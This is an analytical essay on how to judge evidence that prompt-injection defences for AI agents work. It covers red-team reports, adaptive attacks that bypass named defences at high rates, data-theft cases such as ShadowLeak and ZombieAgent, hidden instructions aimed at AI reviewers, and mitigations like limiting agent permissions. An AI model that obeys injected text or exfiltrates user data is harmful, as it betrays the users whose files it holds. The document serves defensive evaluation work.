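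Human attackers repeat themselves as well. The organizers of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena removed exact duplicates but counted an attack as new if even one character differed. They later found a cluster of 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one participant, that covered 21 scenarios and nine models. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* grouped 1,433 winning attacks from a separate contest and found that many used the same move in different settings. It is alarming when one technique works so widely, but the number of successful attacks then overstates how many different techniques attackers found.

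A count of attacks therefore measures effort better than coverage. The mail assistant's team should ask for the number of distinct techniques and how many first appeared late in the test. If testers were still finding new techniques on the last day, there are probably more to find. If new techniques stopped appearing early, the testers may have found nearly everything or run out of ideas, and the team cannot tell which from the count alone.

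A second, independent team can help estimate how many techniques remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds ten techniques that work, another finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, so its eight techniques are probably about 40 percent of the total, which would be about 20. Together the teams have found 14, leaving about six undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if both teams favour the same familiar techniques, which He and colleagues' results suggest may happen.

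### Whether red teaming is a show of diligence

In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues on Microsoft's AI red team advise testers to start from what a system can do and where people use it, rather than from a list of attacks. They found that simple methods often work as well as gradient-based ones. In one case the weakness was an outdated video-processing component, which a conventional security test might have found. They distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarking, and they recommend automation to cover more ground but insist that people must still judge the results. Their last lesson is that securing an AI system is never complete.

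These lessons come from a company's account of its own products, which does not report how many attacks were attempted or how many products withstood them. They support the possibility claim well, and the feasibility claim for the products in the case studies, but they cannot show how common such flaws are.

The best-known criticism comes from Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, who reviewed public cases from industry and a large body of research in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). They found little agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it, what testers should look for, or what they should report. They concluded that treating it as a remedy for every risk comes close to security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. Outsiders learn almost nothing if a company can choose the testers, the scope and the definition of success, and then publish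 only that it "conducted extensive red teaming".

Defenders of red teaming can point out that it finds real flaws, which companies then fix. A working attack is equally good evidence whether the company ordered the test out of concern or for publicity. Feffer and colleagues allow that companies may use red teaming effectively in private. Competitions answer another part of the criticism, because the company does not choose the attackers. NIST, whose AI centre helped analyse the data from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, argues that human attackers allow better measurement of how defences will hold up against real adversaries. Zou, who works on Gray Swan's competitions, also says that fixed benchmarks create a false sense of security, though his company benefits from that view.

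A red-team report that identifies a flaw is stronger evidence than one that finds none, because a tester can write "no critical issues found" after an afternoon's work or after three months. Aim Labs took about three months to find EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Copilot, so a two-week test might easily have ended with a clean report.

The mail assistant's team can make a clean report more informative by planting several known weaknesses in a test copy of the assistant before the red team starts. If the testers find only one of five planted weaknesses, their failure to find others is weak evidence that the rest of the system is secure. Finding all five shows at least that they can find flaws of that kind, but their report should still list the techniques they tried, the access they had and the hours they spent.

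## Evidence that a control works

The mail assistant's company hopes that a list of approved websites will stop nine in ten thefts that would otherwise succeed. One stolen file would refute a claim that the list stops every theft, but blocked attacks could never prove it, because an untried attack might still work. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry in defences for image classifiers.

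One theft would not refute the nine-in-ten claim. The claim is also hard to test because it concerns a share of attacks, which depends on the attacks adversaries choose.

### "It blocked every test, so it works"

This argument needs five premises:

1. The control was running during the test, and the testers graded every result correctly.
2. The attacks would have succeeded without the control.
3. The test attacks resemble those that real adversaries will use, including adversaries who know about the control.
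4. The system in use matches the tested one and will go on matching it.
5. The control leaves ordinary work intact.

Testers can check the second premise by running the same attacks with the control switched off. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues tested Progent, a program that checks each action an AI agent attempts against a set of rules. On office tasks such as reading a calendar, no attack succeeded with Progent running. None succeeded without it either, apparently because the small model they used answered the user's question and ignored the hostile text. If they had tested only with Progent running, they could have credited it with stopping every attack.

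The fifth premise matters because a filter that blocks all incoming mail would pass every security test. The third premise is usually the weakest because a vendor can rarely know what an adversary will do after studying the product.

### Adaptive evaluation

Many tests use a fixed set of attacks collected before the defence existed. In an adaptive evaluation, the attackers know how the defence works, observe how it responds, and revise their attacks to get past it.

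In 2018, Athalye and colleagues made the case for testing defences with attacks designed for them. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed that they could withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven obscured the model's gradient, so standard attacks failed even though images that would fool the model still existed. With attacks designed for each defence, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. They stayed within the limits that each original paper had set for attackers, so the designers could not object that the test was unfair.

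Those results are old, but the paper's checks for a weak test are still useful. If an attack can change an image without limit and still sometimes fails, it is faulty, because it could have replaced the whole image. Similarly, an attacker with more information should not do worse than one with less.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) did the same for language models. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers used four methods of attack: gradient calculations, a model trained by trial and error, an automated search run by a language model, and human attackers. For each defence, they chose the methods they expected to work best.

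| Approach | Defences | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
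| A separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| A secret hidden from the attacker | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| A secret hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Against fixed attacks, MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had rates as low as 1 percent. The tests used several benchmarks, so the table does not rank the defences.

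The human attackers did best. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges, and together they beat every challenge. On a subset of scenarios used to compare the two methods, people succeeded in all of them and the automated search in 69 percent. Even so, people's success rate per submission could be low. Against MELON, it ranged from 0.0 to 2.4 percent, depending on the model.

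The rates per submission are also a poor measure of what a defence contributes. On one Gemini model, 23.8 percent of submissions got past PromptGuard, while 9.3 percent succeeded in the matching challenge without it. The filter probably did not help the attackers. Participants chose what to submit and when, so the skill and effort behind the submissions may have differed between the two challenges.

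Nasr and colleagues showed that the original tests could not support the claims based on them, not that the defences are useless. They deliberately gave attackers ample computing power, and the automated attacks on filters could see each filter's confidence score, which a stranger emailing a company would not normally see. They also accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks, which could help the mail assistant considerably, since criminals often prefer crude methods. But the team can't use a filter's results on a fixed list of attacks to estimate how well it would stop a determined attacker.

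### Newer defences and stronger attackers

By late 2026, adaptive testing had become common enough to raise the new problem of how to tell a strong defence from a weak attack. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist prompt injection, tested its defence with the automated attack tool PISmith. On most configurations, PISmith never had even a partial success to learn from, so it could not improve. The paper did not count this in the defence's favour, stating that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". That was the right decision, because a useless attack would have produced the same result as a perfect defence.

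*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's measured resistance depends on the attacker. Fewer than 1 percent of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's prompt injection competition succeeded against recent Gemini models. The Google DeepMind team then built an attacker from 16 cooperating AI agents and ran it on 100 scenarios. When the agents used any of three weaker Gemini models, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios, with up to 150 queries allowed in each. When the agents used Gemini 4 Argon itself, the target model resisted in 87 scenarios, and in 66 with the full budget of 320 queries.

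A tester who had only the weaker attackers could have applied the rule of three to those 100 scenarios and reported a success rate below about 3 percent. That limit would have been valid for those attackers, but the stronger attacker succeeded in 13 percent of scenarios on the same budget and 34 percent on the larger one.

The 34 percent figure does not estimate how often criminals could steal data through Gemini. The team had switched off the defences outside the model. The attackers' goals were also harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, so the model could not resist just by recognizing dangerous actions. In a smaller test with Google's outer defences on, a version of the attacker succeeded against an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, in 6 of 80 scenarios with 25 queries each. That version used a weaker model to run the attack, so its success rate is not an upper limit. The main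 finding is still credible, partly because Google had little to gain from publishing it.

Other adaptive tests found a smaller effect. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each of several defences. On a small Qwen model, this average rose from 21.7 percent with fixed attacks to 41.8 percent with adaptive ones, and on a Llama model it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Attacks on PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign succeeded at most 50 percent of the time, well below the rates that Nasr and colleagues obtained. The two studies used different models and attackers, so neither set of figures is a fixed property of the defences.

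*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) tested nine configurations against an attacker that learned over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was ordinary program code that checked each response before the user received it. It let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Because those attacks built on one another, the rule of three would give a far too optimistic limit on the failure rate. The attacker was also after a few secrets planted for the test, and a program can search for a known password much more easily than it can recognize every sensitive passage in a company's contracts.

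### Proofs about the wrong threat

A proof seems to avoid the asymmetry, because it can cover every attack of a defined kind, including untried ones. For image classifiers, such a proof is called a certificate of robustness. It guarantees that no change to the image smaller than a stated distance will alter the model's answer.

In one common method, randomized smoothing, the model classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and the most frequent answer wins. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the certified distance as

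*r* = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*a*) − Φ⁻¹(*b*)]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, *a* is a cautious estimate of the share of copies that receive the winning answer, *b* is the corresponding estimate for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The distance grows as the answers become more consistent.

Cullen and colleagues then imagine a classifier that ignores the image and always gives the same class 75 percent of the votes. If there are two classes, the formula certifies every image to a distance of about 0.67σ. The certificate is true, since small changes never alter the answer, but the classifier has learned nothing. A certificate therefore does not show that an answer is correct or that the image is clean. If an attacker altered the image before it reached the model, the formula may certify a wrong answer.

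The certificate may also measure the wrong kind of change. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If an attacker changes every value by δ, the usual measure of total distance is δ multiplied by the square root of 150,528, or about 388δ. If the values run from 0 to 1, changing each by a single brightness step, 1/255, gives a distance of about 1.5. Hardly anyone would notice the change, but a certificate that covers only distances below 1 does not guarantee that the attack would fail. These certificates are also unlikely to cover rotations of the image.

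Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates may provide more security theatre than security, especially if a company drops other safeguards because it has one. They accept the objection that partial protection is better than none. That objection is convincing when an adversary can make only small changes, but not for the mail assistant, because the sender of a hostile email writes the whole text.

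Conventional software has the same problem. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, describes seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers proved that it kept information confidential, using 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. The proof did not cover timing, and four years later researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that broke the guarantee by exploiting timing differences in processors. Böhme proposes treating each such attack as a counterexample and using it to correct both the system and the method that was supposed to protect it.

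Proofs can still remove whole classes of error. *The HACMS program* describes how John Regehr used an automated tool to find 325 bugs in compilers, which turn source code into programs a computer can run. One of the compilers, CompCert, had a proof of correctness. Its bugs were in a part the proof did not cover and in the proof's assumptions about hardware. After about six years of processor time, the tool had found no errors in the verified part of the kind it found in every other compiler.

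Some defences for language models now combine proof with measurement. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) offers a proof that hostile text cannot authorize an action or change which operation the system performs. Adaptive attackers also failed to cross this boundary in 30 scenarios, but the proof is much stronger evidence, because 30 failures alone would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 10 percent. The paper relies on testing to assess whether hostile text can influence the wording of an answer. The defence stopped 94 percent of a fixed set of injected instructions, which gives a buyer less reason for confidence than the proof does.

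### Limits on permissions and data flow

Some controls assume that a model may obey hostile text, so they restrict what the model can do instead of trying to recognize the text. CaMeL and Progent are two examples. CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, and ordinary program code checks this before the agent acts.

Part of the evidence for these controls comes from inspection. If the company removes the mail assistant's ability to load links, testers don't need to send it 300 hostile emails to confirm that it can't load a link. They still have to check for every other way the assistant could send data out.

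Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard benchmark, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. Its designers also found that information could leak indirectly, and their threat model excludes attacks that only make the model produce misleading text, such as a false summary.

Most published results for such systems come from fixed attack sets, so Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test on Progent. They averaged three runs:

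| Area | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average, which is a warning sign because an attacker who knows about the defence can always fall back on the standard attack. If the attacker used the better of the two in each area, the mean success rate would be about 4.8 percent, and Progent would have prevented about 81 percent of the successful attacks. That is a large reduction, but less than nine in ten.

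Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may have been weak and call the result one small-scale data point. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle. They also report that, with Progent running, the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2 to 27.1 percent, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to the model.

### What monitoring adds

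Of these methods, only field monitoring collects data on real adversaries, but it seldom measures a control's effect well. The company's log could show how often the approved list blocked a request, but some of those requests would be harmless links, and the log would not show how many thefts got past the list.

The company could instead compare losses with and without the control. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains why this comparison often fails when attacks are rare. If an attack affects one user in a million each year, a study would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to detect any benefit. Like lifeboats on a ship that never sinks, a control can also be valuable without making a visible difference.

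The table applies each kind of evidence to the list of approved websites.

| Evidence | What it could show | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack set | The list stops attacks that people already know | Whether it stops someone who has studied it |
| Adaptive test | Skilled testers with a stated budget could not get past it | Whether a stronger attacker could |
| Formal proof | The checking code never permits a request to an unlisted site | Whether an outsider could collect data through a listed site |
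| Inspection of permissions and data flow | Every link the assistant loads goes through the check | Whether somebody later adds another route |
| Field monitoring | How many requests the list blocks in real use | How many thefts it misses |

### What a vendor's fix has to show

After a researcher reports an attack, the vendor often announces that it has fixed the problem. Customers should at least expect evidence that the original attack now fails, and even this requires knowing how often it used to work. If it worked once in twenty tries, it would have to fail 59 times in a row for testers to be 95 percent confident that the rate had fallen (0.95 to the 59th power is about 0.049). EchoLeak's earlier success rate is unknown, so outsiders cannot calculate how many tries a retest needed.

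The vendor should also show that variants of the attack fail. *ZombieAgent*, a report by the security company Radware, documents what can happen when a vendor does not. Radware had earlier found ShadowLeak, a flaw that let anyone who could email a ChatGPT user extract data from that user's Gmail account. According to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), OpenAI learned of the flaw on 18 June 2025 and patched it in early August.

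OpenAI also restricted how ChatGPT could use web addresses, to stop earlier attacks of this kind, probably including ShadowLeak. On 26 September, Radware reported a way around the restriction. The attacker again only had to send an email, and the theft began when the user asked ChatGPT to do something with Gmail. Bugcrowd, which received the report for OpenAI, reproduced the attack on 30 September. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the first report.

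Radware sells protection for AI agents, and it reports a 100 percent success rate without giving the number of attempts. But Bugcrowd's reproduction makes the account more reliable than most reports of this type. The August patch may well have stopped the original attack, so the patch could have passed a retest that used only that attack.

According to The Hacker News (2026), Google strengthened Gemini's defences against indirect prompt injection, a researcher named Yair then got around them, and the company issued another patch. There is no evidence that anyone used the technique in a real attack.

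The assistant must also still handle normal use after the fix. The vendor should run the same ordinary tasks before and after the change, including tasks that depend on outside content, such as adding a meeting from an email to a calendar. A fix that makes the assistant ignore all external mail would stop the attack but remove much of the product's value.

Finally, the fix must still work after the model changes. Kurakin and colleagues provide some evidence that old attacks remain useful for testing this. They gave their attacking agents a collection of strategies that had worked on an older version of Gemini, then tested them on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The collection raised the success rate from 9 to 27 percent when a weaker model ran the agents, but made almost no difference with the strongest model (65 and 66 percent), presumably because that model could find its own strategies. A vendor should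 therefore keep its old attacks for retesting, but also give its testers better tools as models improve. Customers will find this hard to do themselves because, as Kurakin and colleagues note, most researchers do not release their adaptive attackers, for fear of misuse.

### Safety cases

A company with results from several kinds of test still has to explain why those results together show that a control protects the system. A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* describes its parts. The main claim must be specific enough for someone to judge whether it is true. The writer may divide it into sub-claims, each with an argument that explains why the evidence supports it.

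The mail assistant's team might claim that, until the August retest, an outsider who can only send email cannot use the assistant to obtain an internal file. A hypothetical safety case for this claim could have four sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Loading links is the assistant's only way to send data out | A dated inventory of its tools and permissions | An administrator lets it send mail |
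| It cannot load a link to an unlisted site | Inspection of the checking code and a test of each route | A route that skips the check |
| An outsider cannot collect data through a listed site | A review of every site and an adaptive test by people who know the list | A gap like the one in EchoLeak |
| The first three sub-claims will stay true until August | A rule that any change to tools, permissions or the list triggers a new review | A change that nobody reports to the team |

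The argument is that a hostile email cannot cause a file to leak if there is only one exit, the company controls it, and no approved destination passes data on. None of these sub-claims depends on the model resisting hostile text, so the provider could replace the model without weakening the case, as long as the assistant's tools stayed the same. For the same reason, a better score on a prompt injection benchmark would not strengthen it. Because the sub-claims are separate, a critic can also challenge them one at a time. For example, finding a second exit would refute the first sub-claim, regardless of the evidence for the others.

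A tidy safety case can still be wrong, because its writer decides which sub-claims to include and may overlook an important one. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) counts assurance cases among the forms of partial evidence that make gaps in understanding easier to see and manage. Dykstra argues that people responsible for a system should state their assumptions and remaining unknowns, let others inspect their evidence, assign responsibility, and update all of this as the system changes. For the mail assistant, somebody should be responsible for each row of the table, and the administrator who can change the assistant's permissions should know who that is.

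### Claims that a control is necessary

A safety case argues that certain controls are sufficient, and one successful attack can refute it. Vendors and auditors often claim instead that a control is necessary, for example that no company is secure without a prompt injection filter. Herley argues that no observation could refute such a claim.

To refute the claim that a company needs a filter to be secure, someone would have to find a secure company without one. But nobody can observe that a company is secure, only that nothing has gone wrong so far. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident. This does not refute the claim that longer passwords are necessary, because someone could still guess his.

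Lists of required controls tend to grow because people treat a new attack as a reason to add a control, but don't accept any number of years without an attack as a reason to remove one. Herley gives the example of a person with 100 accounts who follows the advice to use a different random password for each. At a moderate strength of 40 bits per password, that person would have to memorize as much information as the first 1,362 digits of pi. Each password protects against a real danger, but nobody can meet the requirement if all of them are treated as necessary.

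Saying that a control "improves security" is not enough if no result would count against that claim. When a control makes no visible difference, its supporters can say, perhaps correctly, that it is a backup, that attackers found an easier route, or that attacks are too rare to measure.

Herley proposes stating the conditions under which the control should make an observable difference. The mail assistant's team could write: "In an adaptive test where at least 20 percent of hostile emails obtain a file without the approved list, no more than 2 percent will do so with it." If the test meets that condition and 8 percent obtain a file with the list, the claim is false, and the team has to improve the list or lower its estimate of how much the list helps. If the rate is the same with and without the list, the team has a reason to remove it.

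## How evidence should guide the choice of controls

A company that has assessed an attack still has to decide whether to act, which kind of control to use, and how soon to install it. Evidence that is strong for one of these decisions can be nearly useless for another.

The decision to adopt a control depends on whether the attack is feasible, how much harm it could do and how much of a burden the control would be. Evidence of attempts matters less when the burden is small. The mail assistant's team can turn off a feature that hardly anyone uses without knowing how often criminals send hostile emails, but it needs some idea of how often they do before spending $300,000 a year on a control.

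The kind of control depends on how the attack works. A detailed demonstration is more useful than a report of a theft with no technical content, because it shows which product features the attacker needed. The team also has to know how well each control performs in tests and how much ordinary work it would prevent. A log full of hostile emails helps little with this choice, because it supports buying a filter, tightening permissions or removing a tool equally well.

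Urgency depends mostly on whether anyone has tried the attack, how many people could already carry it out, and whether the company could undo the damage. An attack that any stranger can send by email is more urgent than an equally harmful one that requires a stolen copy of the model. Urgency can also affect the choice of control, because a crude measure that takes an afternoon to set up may be worth using while the company builds a better one.

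### A cost model for hardened models

A hardened model is one whose developers have trained it to resist hostile inputs, usually at some cost in accuracy on ordinary ones. Raff and colleagues offer a simple model of when that exchange is worthwhile. It has five quantities:

- *A* is the accuracy of the standard model.
- *z* is the accuracy that hardening gives up.
- *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks.
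- cₙ is the cost of an ordinary error.
- cₐ is the cost of an error on a hostile input.

The model assumes that every attack on the standard model succeeds and that no attack on the hardened one does. The hardened model still makes ordinary mistakes on hostile inputs, at the same rate as on any others. The two models then cost the same when

cₙ·(1 − *p*)·(1 − *A*) + cₐ·*p* = cₙ·(1 − *p*)·(1 − *A* + *z*) + cₐ·*p*·(1 − *A* + *z*)

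The left side is the cost of the standard model's errors, first on ordinary inputs and then on attacks. The right side is the same for the hardened model. Collecting terms gives

cₐ·*p*·(*A* − *z*) = cₙ·(1 − *p*)·*z*

where the left side is now what hardening saves on attacks and the right side is what it costs on ordinary inputs. Solving for *z* gives the largest loss of accuracy that a company should accept:

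*z* = *p*·cₐ·*A* / (cₙ·(1 − *p*) + cₐ·*p*)

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the permitted loss in accuracy reduces to *z* = *A*·*p*. With 95 percent accuracy (*A*) and 1 percent hostile inputs (*p*), the permitted loss is 0.95 percentage points, so the hardened model must be at least 94.05 percent accurate. Few hardened models lose so little accuracy, and Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building a hardened model.

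The two kinds of error often have unequal costs. An honest customer who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, whereas a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. If an attack error costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the permitted loss of accuracy is 0.95/1.99, or about 48 points. By this calculation, the company should prefer a hardened model that is right only 47 percent of the time. A coin toss would do better on a yes-or-no question, so this result is best read as a reason to use neither model for the task as it stands.

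The equation is more useful for finding the attack rate above which hardening is worthwhile. If hardening lowers accuracy by five points and all errors are equally harmful, it is worthwhile when more than 5.3 percent of inputs are attacks. If errors on attacks are 100 times as harmful as other errors, the threshold falls to 0.056 percent, or about one input in 1,800. To find an upper bound on *p*, a company can carefully check a random sample of the model's decisions, as Raff and colleagues recommend. By the rule of three, it would have to check about 5,400 decisions and find no attacks to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 1,800. The checkers would also have to be able to recognize an attack.

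Hardening reduces accuracy and makes training more expensive. Raff and colleagues estimate that it can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. If either type of error costs $10 and hardening lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, the hardened model in the first example would save 4.5 cents per decision, or $45,000 per million decisions. Hardening is worthwhile only if the extra training costs less than the total saved.

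In their commentary on the equation, Raff and colleagues mistakenly write that a hardened model helps most when the standard model is least accurate. The permitted loss rises with *A*, because stopping an attack is worth more if the model then gets the answer right.

### What the equation leaves out

The equation uses a fixed attack rate, although attackers respond to what a company does. If hardening works, they may move to another target, and the company will be left with a less accurate model and few attacks to stop. If the company does nothing and one fraud succeeds, others may copy it. A better calculation would use two attack rates, one for each choice, but a company will find it hard to get evidence for the rate under the choice it has not made.

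The assumption of perfect protection is also unrealistic, because many defences have failed adaptive tests. If hardening stops only a share *s* of attacks, the permitted loss becomes *s*·*p*·cₐ·*A* / (cₙ·(1 − *p*) + *s*·*p*·cₐ). When *s* is one half, the permitted loss falls from 0.95 to about 0.48 points in the equal-cost example and from 48 to 32 points in the 100-to-1 example. The assumption that every attack on the standard model succeeds is too pessimistic. Both assumptions favour hardening, so correcting them would strengthen the advice against it.

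Raff and colleagues estimate the rate of white-box attacks at roughly zero because the attacker would need too much inside information. That reason did not apply to Gmail's file-sorting model, which anyone could download. A company should check what outsiders can obtain before it relies on this estimate.

The equation's most serious omission is that it compares only two models. Raff and colleagues discuss the alternatives separately, and several are cheap. A company can require a credit card at sign-up, add hand-written rules that limit when it acts on a prediction, or retrain every quarter so that an attack developed against the old version may stop working. It can also attach a digital signature to each training example and its label, which would expose later tampering. For the tax office that lost $77 million to fake faces, Raff and colleagues suggest in-person registration and a cryptographic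 key for each taxpayer.

Cheap controls also weaken the case for expensive ones. If a sign-up check cuts hostile inputs from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the permitted loss of accuracy at equal costs falls from 0.95 points to less than 0.1. A company should therefore work out the cost of simple measures first, then apply the equation to the remaining attack rate.

### Fixing one attack or removing its condition

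A vendor can respond to a demonstrated attack by blocking that attack or by removing a condition that a whole class of attacks depends on. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists 17 products and features, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025, in which people had found the same pattern of data theft. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left, but the pattern then appeared in another product.

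An agent has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" when it can access private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents an attacker from using the agent to steal private data, whatever instructions the attacker writes. Inspection can usually confirm that a feature is gone, whereas a narrow fix has to work against endless variants of the attack.

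Removing any of the three capabilities makes the mail assistant less useful. Without access to internal files, it could not answer questions about them, and without access to outside mail, it would lose much of its purpose. Removing its ability to send data out usually does the least harm to its usefulness, but it is easy to miss a channel. Willison counts even a link that the assistant displays for the user to click, because the address can carry stolen data.

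The combination explains theft but not other harms. A related rule from Meta allows an agent at most two of the three features in any session without human approval. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, considers both this approach and Meta's rule helpful for limiting damage but notes that attacks have worked with only two of the features present. For example, the Gemini assistant that opened a window did not need to send any data out.

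Fogel also warns that lists of permitted actions made some attacks easier, because the commands the agent needed were already approved.

Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, advises assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. He recommends treating the model as if it were as malicious as possible, so that the main limit on harm is what the surrounding system lets it do. This approach covers the model's own mistakes as well as attacks. The team also doesn't have to estimate how skilled an attacker must be, because the evidence it needs is an inventory of tools and permissions.

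Rescorla describes limiting damage as only a partial solution. Limits can stop an agent from sending a file, but not from giving a biased answer. He cites a 2025 study that found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 18 papers on a preprint site. It is unclear whether any of the instructions worked, but such an attack needs only a model that reads the paper and a person who trusts the model's verdict. The model's resistance to such instructions is still a large part of the protection against this kind of harm. A company that followed the worst-case assumption literally would see no reason to pay for a more resistant model, which would be a mistake wherever people act on what the model writes.

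Narrow fixes are still worth having because they are quick, rarely remove a feature that customers want, and stop people from copying a published attack. However, it is a mistake to consider the problem solved once a fix is released.

### Whether anyone expects to prevent prompt injection

Choosing between these approaches is harder because, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a complete fix for prompt injection is unlikely. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that the familiar comparison with SQL injection is dangerous. Database software can enforce a separation between commands and data, which gives developers a proper remedy for SQL injection. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, so prompt injection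 may never have such a remedy.

He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. He advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, mainly through ordinary program code that restricts what the system can do. He recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. He suggests that a task may not suit a language model if the company cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

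The NCSC's later advice follows the same approach. In August 2026 it published interim recommendations for companies that run AI agents, with formal guidance still to come. According to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026), it told companies not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model. For riskier uses, it recommended isolating the agent, blocking network connections by default, and keeping the agent's credentials few and short-lived. It also said companies should be able to halt the agent immediately.

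Vendors mostly agree that they cannot completely prevent prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the problem as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Writing about Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic said that no browser agent is immune and that even a 1 percent attack success rate is a meaningful risk. *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2 December 2026) quotes the company's chief, Mick McNeil, as saying, "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection."

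A vendor's admission that its protection is incomplete is fairly credible, because the vendor would sell more by promising complete protection. The admission is also convenient for the vendor, since a customer who has heard it will find it harder to blame the vendor for a theft.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, considers prevention impossible in general but sees models getting better at blocking specific cases. The Claude Opus 5 results, in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, are consistent with this view. A company can therefore expect fewer attacks to succeed against each new model, but it should still design its product on the assumption that some will.

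OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find injections that work on its Atlas browser agent, then retrained the agent against them. But OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that filtering inputs is not enough, because the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people, and spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie. The company therefore added a check on outgoing data. If ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, the check either blocks the transmission or shows the user the data and asks for confirmation. Because the check doesn't depend on recognizing the attack, it can help even against attacks nobody has seen before.

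### Attacks in use or severe attacks first

Security teams disagree about how much weight to give attacks that criminals already use. Some would address these first, because budgets are limited and an attack in use has at least proved worth someone's effort. CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities supports this approach. Others would act early on attacks that could do severe or permanent damage, because these appear in the records only after someone has been harmed.

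Prompt injection is a good test case for the dispute. In *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, Coker (2026) reports that it still tops the risk list published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which ranks threats to software. A ranking based only on incidents would probably put it lower.

David C uses the history of SQL injection to argue for acting early. People first described the attack in the 1990s, but few websites had protected themselves by the time attacks peaked around 2010. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches, and he expects a similar wave if companies build language models into everything without planning for injection. The warning is reasonable, but one example cannot show that early action is usually worthwhile. People remember SQL injection because it became common, and are less likely to remember alarming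 attacks that criminals never adopted, some of which companies may have spent money to prevent.

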